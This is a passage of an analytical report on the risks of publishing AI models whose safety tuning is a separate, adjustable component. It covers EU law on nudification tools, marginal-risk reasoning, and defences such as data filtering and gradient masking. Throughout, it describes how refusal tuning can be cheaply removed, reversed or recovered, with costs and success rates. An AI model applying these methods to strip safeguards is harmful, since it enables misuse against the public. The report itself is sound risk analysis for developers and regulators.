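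The second test matters for strength settings because it takes account of a system's "user-facing functionalities". A slider is one of those, and moving it is ordinary use, not technical modification. The regulation does not mention strength settings, but on a plain reading an operator has to judge its service at the lowest setting users can reach. Good behaviour at s = 1 would not excuse a service that produces banned images at s = 0.3.

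The European Union lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with cleaner training data, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. A control that weakens refusals therefore weakens one of these safeguards, but it is not illegal in itself, because the others may be enough. Those others must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. An operator that sells a filter bypass for an image model capable of producing such material would find this hard to show.

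The table applies these rules to several kinds of control.

| Control in an image service | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Film grain or lighting | No objection to the control, though the service still needs safeguards if it can readily make banned images |
| Body shape, for invented adults | Outside the ban, which protects identifiable people |
| Body shape, for photos of real people | Banned material if the result is realistic, exposes more of an intimate part and lacks the person's consent |
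| Strength of the safety tuning | Acceptable only if the remaining safeguards are adequate at the lowest setting |
| Undressing people in photos | Banned, unless the service reliably obtains and can demonstrate their consent |

The exception for invented people does not apply to children. A box where the uploader ticks "I have permission" would probably not satisfy the last row, because it records only the uploader's claim. The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, medical uses, or edits that do not expose more of anyone, such as brightening the background.

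A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the banned material on purpose, so accidental generation does not count. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a critical commentary in Swedish, says that the ban now covers private individuals too. That is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, though criminal law may still apply to them. An operator therefore keeps its own duties as a provider even if its terms of use put all the responsibility on the user.

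National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, individuals can also complain to them or go to court. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, and a company with a turnover of €1 billion up to €70 million. Firms that have just outgrown the small-business category don't get the lower limit under this ban, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €35 million.

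Operators should also consider laws outside the EU. The UK has created offences for these tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on those offences.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines that may soon reduce some of the uncertainty about the EU rules. It is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so an operator with a strength setting could ask for an explicit answer on user controls. In the meantime, the safest course for an image service is to keep its safety tuning at full strength for everyone and let users adjust only style.

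When testing for compliance, an operator can check for non-consensual images using photos of adults who have agreed to the test, but testing for child abuse material could itself be a crime. The European Union allows such tests where national law provides a defence, so an operator needs legal advice before running one.

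## Whether detachable tuning makes an open release riskier

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can bypass a limit on the strength setting. Publishing a single file with the tuning merged into the weights seems safer, because the file has no strength setting to change. How much safer it is depends on what else is public, since most open models can lose their refusals in other ways.

### Four ways to release a model

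| Release | Does the recipient hold the untuned model? | The tuning itself? | The means to reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model plus adapter | Yes | Yes, as its own file | Yes, by changing one number |
| Untuned and tuned models as two files | Yes | Yes, after a subtraction | Yes, after the same subtraction |
| Merged tuned model only | No, unless it is public elsewhere or someone recovers it | Only mixed into the other weights | Not ready-made, but the recipient can train refusals away |
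| Hosted access only | No | No | Only if the server accepts a value below zero |

Someone who has both the untuned and the tuned model can subtract one model's weights from the other's, as Ilharco and colleagues did, and scale the difference like any other component. They can also skip the subtraction, since the probability formula needs only the two models' outputs. *Emulated Disalignment* used such pairs to reverse safety tuning.

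Developers often publish a model from both before and after alignment tuning. For example, Liu and colleagues used two public versions of Zephyr-7B. Krea released its image model Krea 2 in a "Raw" version from before the last stages of training and a "Turbo" version from after them. A developer who has already published both versions gives away little by publishing an adapter as well.

The adapter does have one advantage for a misuser, because it can isolate the refusal training from other changes. Subtracting Krea 2 Raw from Turbo would give a file of 12 billion numbers, or 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, containing everything the later training changed. Reversing all of that would probably spoil the pictures. An adapter trained only on refusals is smaller and leaves other abilities mostly alone, which makes it useful for both adjustment and misuse.

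### Why detachability may add little

Someone who has only merged weights must remove the safety tuning without having it as a separate component, but this has been cheap for years. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed it from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests and the altered version refused three, based on a count of standard refusal phrases. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU went from 0.62 to 0.63, so the test detected no loss of ability.

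Removing the safeguards from a much stronger model is still cheap in 2026. Vonk (2026), describing an analysis by Anthropic in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In that analysis, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, did so in 56.

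Many attackers would not need to remove any tuning. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model.

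Larger models are somewhat protected because removing their refusals is harder and can damage their performance, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. But people have removed refusals from large open models within days of release, and researchers have done the same to a model with a trillion weights. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a project whose researchers simulated many kinds of tampering and concluded that today's defences do not appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe.

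#### Recovering the untuned model

Merging does not always hide the untuned weights either. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered a model's original weights with high precision using only several public versions of it, each with a different adapter merged in. One target was a preference-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and in the published examples the recovered model's answers matched the original model's word for word.

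The attack works only if the attacker has several adapter-tuned versions of the same model. In 2024, the researchers knew of no major model family whose developer had published multiple versions with alignment tuning from adapters. A strength setting could change this, because a developer who didn't want to ship a dial might instead publish cautious, standard and relaxed versions as merged files, all made with adapters from one hidden model. If these versions differed only in strength, recovery would be easier still, because two points on a straight line determine the rest of it. Merging therefore hides the untuned model best when the developer publishes only one merged version.

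### What a separate component adds

The dollar cost of retraining a model doesn't reflect the skill and patience required. Someone has to prepare examples, rent hardware and notice when the result has broken. Moving a slider requires none of this, and a popular program for running models at home could put the slider on its main screen.

This objection was stronger a few years ago. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that stripping a model of its alignment tuning used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Free software has automated the work and can finish in minutes.

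Small adapter files are also a danger however the developer packages the model, because an outsider who trains refusals away can store that change as a small adapter. Such files spread easily. The adapter that Hu and colleagues made for GPT-3, for example, is small enough to send through many chat apps.

With the developer's own adapter, by contrast, a misuser doesn't need to distribute anything, only to know that the setting can go to zero and below. This weakens one of the few controls left after release, the moderation of sites where people share models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the main such site, bans models designed to disrupt systems or generate malicious code. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. It could hardly remove a developer's official release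 just because the model stops refusing when someone leaves out the adapter file.

Reversing the tuning goes further than removing it, but it can add little compliance to what people can already get by retraining a model. Retraining can also push a model past the untuned level. Lermen and colleagues' version refused almost nothing, and CTC at West Point tested two stripped models that complied with 89% and 100% of requests related to terrorism.

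A reversed adapter could still make a model volunteer harmful material. OpenAI's accidentally reversed GPT-2 wrote explicit text in response to innocent prompts, which a model that merely complies with requests would not do. This shows that such behavior is possible, but one accident with a small, old model is little evidence of how often a reversed adapter would cause it.

A separate adapter also lets an operator release the model from its tuning by accident, by forgetting to load the adapter. This cannot happen with a merged file. An operator may weaken merged tuning by training the model on something else, but that requires a deliberate change to the model, after which a careful operator would test it again.

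### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a newly released model. If the developer publishes only merged weights, 20% of them succeed by retraining it. If the developer publishes a dial, 60% succeed. The number of successful misusers that the dial adds is

N × (share who succeed with the dial − share who would succeed without it)

which is 10,000 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 4,000.

If someone has posted a copy of the merged model without refusals, and 58% of the 10,000 people can find and run it, the dial adds only 10,000 × (0.60 − 0.58) = 200 people.

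| Situation without the dial | People who succeed anyway | Added by the dial |
|---|---|---|
| They must retrain the model themselves | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Ready-made copies are available | 5,800 | 200 |

Copies take time to appear. If the 10,000 people arrive evenly over a year and the first copy appears after a week, about 192 of them arrive before it. The dial adds 77 of these people (40%) and 196 of the remaining 9,808 (2%). The total of 273 is much closer to 200 than to 4,000.

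Suppose 10% of the same people, or 1,000, could get what they want from a hosted model by rewording their requests. Publishing merged weights would raise that number to 5,800 once ready-made copies appeared, and publishing the weights with the dial would raise it to 6,000. Of the 5,000 additional people, 4,800 would succeed because the developer published the weights at all, and only 200 because the release included the dial.

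These shares are all invented, and they count people rather than harm. People who can retrain a model may also be the most able to carry out a sophisticated attack, in which case the extra users the dial adds would each do less damage. But CTC at West Point is most concerned about isolated people who radicalise themselves, and many of them would lack the skill to retrain a model.

### The supply of modified models

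Whether the real figure is closer to 200 or to 4,000 depends on how easily people can get a model that someone else has stripped of its alignment tuning. In May 2026, Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July, but that count covers three labels, so the difference does not show growth between May and July.

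People repackage the same model for different hardware, so the number of files can exceed the number of distinct models. Downloads are a better sign of demand. Alice, which sells protection against such risks, reports millions of recent downloads of open models that independent developers had modified to remove refusals. The number of users may be lower, because one person or automated system can download a file many times.

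There is much less evidence about what people do with these models, because they run on private computers where no developer can see the requests. Michigan Public's examples include X accounts whose owners said they had made pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls received advice on removing a model's alignment tuning. These cases show that criminals and extremists are interested in such models, but not how many succeed.

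The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cites a tracker of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got operational help from AI. These cases are linked to over 70 deaths. The tracker covers at least 11 AI tools and is not limited to models whose safety tuning was removed, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from removing it.

In September 2026, The Decoder reported that a start-up was selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusal training. Renascence, summarizing that report in *Open-weight AI models now sold with safety filters stripped* (2026), says the company markets the service for red-teaming (testing systems by attacking them). It was reportedly easy to get malware instructions from the model. According to Fame Systems (2026), the company runs the model itself and doesn't offer the altered weights for download, so people can use it even if they cannot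 run a large model themselves.

According to a spokesperson cited in Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company's models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The operator of a hosted service can also identify customers and close their accounts, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. But customers need neither hardware nor technical skill, so the service is about as convenient as a strength setting that users can change.

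Some people want such models for legitimate reasons. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, says police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. These uses explain part of the demand and make it hard for a host or regulator to treat every stripped model as illicit.

Developers of famous models should therefore assume that a copy without safeguards will be available soon after release. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, notes that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution is a different problem. His point supports the worry about ease of use. But for the best-known models, the wide distribution that a dial might cause has already happened.

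The assumption is weaker for an obscure model. It may be that nobody bothers to remove the tuning from a small company's specialised chemistry assistant, and a dial would then be the easiest way to misuse it. Fewer people will probably try to misuse such a model, but it may know more about its subject than the popular ones.

### How much removal unlocks

The danger from a model without its safeguards depends on its knowledge as well as on how readily it answers. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI measured both. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights, before and after removing their safeguards.

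To measure willingness, they used 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and recorded the share that each model answered. To measure knowledge, they used WMDP, a multiple-choice test with nearly 4,000 questions. These questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to such weapons and attacks. Multiplying the two results gives an estimate of the model's effective dangerous capability:

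effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is this number after removal minus the number before it.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. Most of the original models, whatever their size, complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while stripped models complied with up to 95%. The next table shows how the gap between original and stripped models grows with model size, using those accuracies and assuming compliance rates of 4% before removal and 95% after.

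| Llama model | Before removal | After removal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.55 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.03 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 | 0.77 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so the tuning had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. A developer who tested only the tuned models would see almost no difference between a small model and a very large one.

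The measure gives a score of 0.25 to a model that knows nothing but answers every request, because each WMDP question has four options. Counting only accuracy above that level, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score, turns the smallest model's 55% into 0.40 and the largest model's 85% into 0.80. The largest model then scores twice as high as the smallest, and the gap grows faster than under the published measure.

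Other weaknesses are harder to correct, and they make the size of the result less reliable than its direction. Choosing the right option on a multiple-choice test is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, and a model may answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones on the same subject. Both model families date from 2024 and had only ordinary safety tuning. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the team's own summary, adds that its small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do.

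One way of removing safeguards made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while another had little effect on quality. With the first method, the losses were smaller in larger models, so people who misuse the most capable models give up the least answer quality.

How much the packaging of a model matters depends on its safety gap. If a stripped model has no dangerous knowledge, it matters little whether the tuning can be removed in a second or a week. A developer with a detachable component can get a first estimate of the gap by running the tests at s = 0. This estimate may be too low, because a stripped model can comply more than the untuned one, so the developer should also test a version that a competent team has tried to strip. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models this way.

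### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a method for assessing open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor first names a specific threat, such as phishing, then works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the assessor asks how much risk the open model adds and how easily society could defend against that added risk. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and uncertainties.

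This method guards against the common error of attributing to a model everything a person could do with it, including things they could have done with information from a library. It also separates two decisions that are easy to confuse, whether to publish the weights and whether to include a dial. Publishing the weights of a capable model may add a great deal of risk compared with hosted access, while adding a dial may add very little compared with publishing merged weights.

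Whether detachable tuning makes an open release riskier depends heavily on the baseline, such as a web search. CTC at West Point describes a pilot test in which assessors compared models' answers with what a competent person could gather online in a similar time. Of 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive material that went beyond public sources. One such answer is a low threshold, but the pilot also tested the models lightly, asking each question once with no follow-up. All but two of the models had their usual safeguards.

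Another baseline is the best model already available. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI found a similar gap in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, came out in June 2026 with overall abilities like those of a closed model from December 2025 and cyber abilities like those of one from February 2026.

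The best open model already stripped of its alignment tuning is a better baseline for misuse than a closed model, whose developer can filter requests and ban users. If a new release is weaker than that stripped model, stripping it gives misusers nothing better than they already had. If the release is the strongest open model yet, no equally capable stripped model exists until someone removes its tuning, so whether the tuning is detachable matters most in those first days.

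#### Objections to the framework

A weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds 200 successful misusers to the 5,800 in the worked example. Each can truthfully say that its release raised the number by less than 4%. Together they raise it by 2,000, or about a third, and nobody has decided on the total. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the number after each release with the number at a fixed date, as well as with the number after the previous release.

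CTC at West Point objects to comparisons that look for one decisive piece of information. A person planning an attack may already have the instructions, and may get more from a model that corrects a misunderstanding or settles a doubt. Hunter likewise found some stripped models alarmingly encouraging, and a search engine doesn't offer encouragement. This is a serious gap in the usual tests. However, the same argument applies to models with their tuning intact, and the pilot does not measure whether encouragement leads to more attacks.

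Evidence of harm also tends to arrive late. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities, Lambert was reconsidering his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

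That wave of disclosures is weak evidence about stripped models in particular. A flaw can be disclosed without being used in an attack, and people who disclose one don't have to say which model, if any, helped them find it. The earlier month without reports was also weak evidence, because a month is a short time and attackers have no reason to reveal which model helped them.

Finally, a release is permanent, but an assessment of it can become outdated. Lermen and colleagues point out that a safe open model would have to withstand every method of removing its safeguards that anyone invents later. They advised that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution".

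These objections bear mainly on whether to publish the weights, and less on whether to release the tuning as a separate adapter or merge it into the model. If the untuned model is already public, a developer can publish the adapter with little added risk, provided they warn operators in the documentation to load it. If the untuned model is private and no comparable stripped model exists, a single merged file is the better choice, because honest users lose only the ability to adjust the tuning's strength. If the model would be dangerous without its refusals, merging would delay their removal by perhaps a few days, so the developer should keep the weights private.

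### Who is responsible after release

A developer who publishes weights can pass on some duties by contract. Krea screens requests and images on its own hosted service but cannot control what others do with the weights. Its licence therefore requires anyone who deploys Krea 2 to filter content, or set up an equivalent review, to prevent images that are unlawful or break Krea's rules. The filtering or review must suit the use.

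This gives Krea a claim against an identifiable business, such as an image service that offers adjustable adapters, but it doesn't help against an anonymous user at home. Krea also reserves the right to update the weights or revoke access if it finds misuse, but neither step changes copies that people have already downloaded.

Other licences require less. GLM-5.3's allows commercial reuse, and Fame Systems gives this as one reason the model suited the start-up that sells a stripped version. Z.ai had announced several layers of protection for the model, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. Such safeguards are harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model, as critics told Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch. A developer who relies on a filter outside the model should require that filter in the licence, as Krea did.

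In the European Union, a person who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider themselves, with duties such as documenting the changes. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out how much computation the original training used, the suggested threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those that pose systemic risk.

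Removing safety tuning takes far less computation than this threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.8 × 10²³. Two hundred dollars buys perhaps 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. With a detachable component, changing s from 1 to 0, or to −1, involves no training at all. Somebody could merge the reversed component into the weights and publish the result without reaching the threshold.

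The test's main purpose is to spare thousands of small businesses a developer's paperwork when they adapt a model to their own documents, and it makes sense for that. But it measures the size of a change, while safety depends on what the change does. A business that escapes these duties may still have others. If it builds a stripped model into a product, it can still be the provider of an AI system, and the ban on nudification tools would apply to it as to anyone else.

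According to Gizmodo, no US federal policy currently requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary safety checks before release exempt open-source models.

Much of the responsibility therefore falls on the businesses that choose a model. In *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models*, the industry analyst Mitch Ashley calls altered copies a supply-chain problem and says that companies need to know where a model came from and who has changed it. A developer can help by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the tuning is in a separate adapter, the developer needs to publish hashes for both the adapter and the main weights, along with the strength at which it tested them. A buyer can use the hashes to confirm that both files are genuine, but not that the operator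 has loaded the adapter or left s at 1, so the buyer still has to test the running service with requests it should refuse.

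## Safeguards that remain when the tuning is removed

A developer who publishes a model's weights should assume that somebody will set s to 0 or below. The decision to publish then depends on what the model can do without its refusals, so the developer should test the model both with and without the tuning before release.

Few developers report retraining their open models for harmful uses before release to see what the models could do. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say they knew of only one leading open model whose developer had reported this, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

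### Why removing a refusal cannot add knowledge

Safety tuning mostly changes what a model will say, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues found almost the same accuracy before and after they removed the tuning from their models. If a model never learned a subject, removing its refusals can't expose knowledge of that subject.

Two hypothetical models have identical safety tuning. When they comply with a dangerous technical request, the first answers correctly 80% of the time, and the second, which never learned the subject, 5% of the time.

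| Strength s | Complies | Correct answer, first model | Correct answer, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| −1 | 95.6% | 76.5% | 4.8% |

Reversal makes both models answer readily, but the second model's answers are still nearly always wrong. The example assumes that the tuning discouraged correct and incorrect answers equally. If it discouraged correct answers more, reversal would favour them, but only those the model already had some chance of giving. Long procedures are harder to guess correctly. A model with a 50% chance of guessing each of ten independent steps gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

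### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove that subject from its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without material related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A keyword search flagged documents with at least two terms from a list and kept the rest, about 92% of the total. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document.

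The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the biology questions from WMDP, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. The researchers had first removed questions that gave the answer away, because always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original test.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biology papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Training on ordinary text, which can weaken refusals by accident, did not restore the knowledge either.

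*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the harder part, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. But nobody knows how much text, or of what quality, someone trying to misuse a model would need.

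Filtering training data works best against people who could retrain a model but couldn't assemble expert material. It does much less against someone who already has the relevant document. In a test of 1,000 questions, models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included a summary of the paper that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could find and read the same paper using a search engine, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that wasn't trained on a subject may also be worse at searching for information about it, as people are with unfamiliar subjects, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

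A second safeguard, circuit breaking, reduced this weakness. It trains a model to disrupt its processing of harmful material, and models trained this way did badly even when they were given the answer. No combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the paper.

#### What filtering does not suit

Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but much less well for general tendencies. Other teams removed toxic text from the training data before safety tuning, and some of their models were easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it, and that producing such behaviour takes no special knowledge. A developer who filters still needs refusal tuning for harassment, fraud and similar requests.

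The results also depend on the subject and the quality of the filter. Casper and colleagues cite one attempt on gpt-oss that had no useful effect, and other work in which the effects of filtering narrow scientific topics did not last. Broad filters also harm legitimate users, because a model trained on less virology is less useful to a vaccine researcher.

Filtering a subject out of the training data may reduce larger models' ability in that subject more than smaller models'. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found this in language models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in models trained on protein sequences with viral proteins left out. As model size increased, the filtered models improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins only 36% as much as unfiltered models did, but 99% as much for other proteins.

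Retraining on the missing viral proteins still undid almost all of this effect, and cost up to about $80 for the largest model. Filtering therefore offers less protection where the missing data is easy to obtain. The main weakness in the evidence for language models is that the experiments were not realistic enough. O'Brien and colleagues' models were not trained as assistants, were weaker than other open models of their size, and answered only short test questions.

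### A large commercial model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed some of the training material for a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a further-trained version of the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at attacking software as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the later training text and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

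Moonshot then compared versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

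The new training raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. One likely reason the reduction was small is that programming skill carries over to attacking programs. Another is that the material was removed late, so the model kept whatever K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the start and chose a subject that is easier to separate from other subjects.

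The absolute scores warrant caution because Moonshot's tasks are probably easier than those in ExploitBench, an outside test. Moonshot's test requires running code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, and Kimi K3 achieved this a third of the time. NIST, the US standards agency, gave K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 did not achieve that outcome on any of the 41 tasks.

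Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the limit of what attackers can do with open weights. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The comparison with DeepSeek's open model is more informative about marginal risk. K3.1 Pro scored lower than that model on Moonshot's test, but would have beaten it without the removal.

The removal probably stops few determined attackers, and defenders lose the same 9.5 points when they look for flaws in their own software. Moonshot's comparison does not show how much retraining would restore the lost skill. Outsiders can now measure this, since TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are public.

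### Making the dangerous knowledge the detachable part

A developer can also put dangerous knowledge, instead of safety tuning, in the separate component and leave that component out of the public release. Someone who has the released weights can multiply a component by any number only if the release includes it.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model so that its knowledge of a chosen subject is stored in a part that can be deleted. Each training example produces a gradient, which specifies how much to change each weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes. Suppose a model has two weights, one general and one reserved for virology, and the gradient from a virology text would change them by 0.2 and 0.3. The software replaces the 0.2 with 0, so only the reserved weight changes. Deleting that weight later removes what the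 model learned from the text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement of the method, developed at Anthropic and called selective gradient masking. The earlier version interrupted signals passing through some layers, which disturbed other learning and let some knowledge of the chosen subject reach the general weights. The new version lets the signals through, then cancels the resulting changes to general weights in every layer. It also switches off the reserved weights during some of the training on ordinary text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

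#### How well the knowledge stayed in place

Filtering and masking both depend on labels marking which texts are dangerous, and these labels are often wrong. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A developer who filters more loosely lets dangerous text through, and the model learns from it normally.

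Masking better tolerates dangerous text that the labelling missed. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the dangerous subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights began to specialise in Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish also changed mostly those weights. The original form of gradient routing removed less of the model's Spanish and damaged its English more.

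In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined biology to the reserved part. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of a normally trained model.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (suppressing the knowledge after training) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
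| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, or about 137 million tokens. An attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text as the original training used, which suggests that the model had to relearn the subject.

Masking was as durable as the stricter filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. However, the model needed 5–6% more training computation to reach the same general ability. For a model that costs $100 million to train, that would add $5–6 million.

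The main benefit for legitimate users is that one training run produces two models. A developer could publish the version without the reserved weights and host the complete one for approved biosecurity researchers. The reserved weights would then need strong protection, because anyone with a leaked copy could add it to the public model and restore the missing knowledge without any training.

These experiments used very small models and harmless subjects, and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues expect a masked model to use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, as filtered models do. Masking may also be unsuitable for a skill like hacking that depends heavily on ordinary programming.

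#### Separating knowledge after training

Most developers already have a trained model and would rather not start again. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move dangerous knowledge in such a model into parts that can be deleted. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which different groups of weights, called experts, do different parts of the work. The method adds new experts, trains the model to use them for the dangerous subject, and then deletes them.

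Deletion alone left much of the knowledge behind. Gradient masking keeps new material out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already know, so with masking alone the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The full method moved more knowledge out of those experts, but the weights left after deletion still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score until a further cleanup. That cleanup should be tested separately against retraining, because attackers have usually been quick to reverse other suppression applied after training.

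### Training that resists removal

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguards hard to train away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a well-known version, TAR. During training, the software simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the weights so that the attempts fail. In outline, it tries to make this total as small as possible:

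loss of ability in θ + λ × loss of safety in A(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and λ sets how much importance the developer gives to resisting that attack. Ordinary safety tuning measures only the safety of θ, so it does not penalize a model that is safe now but easy to make unsafe.

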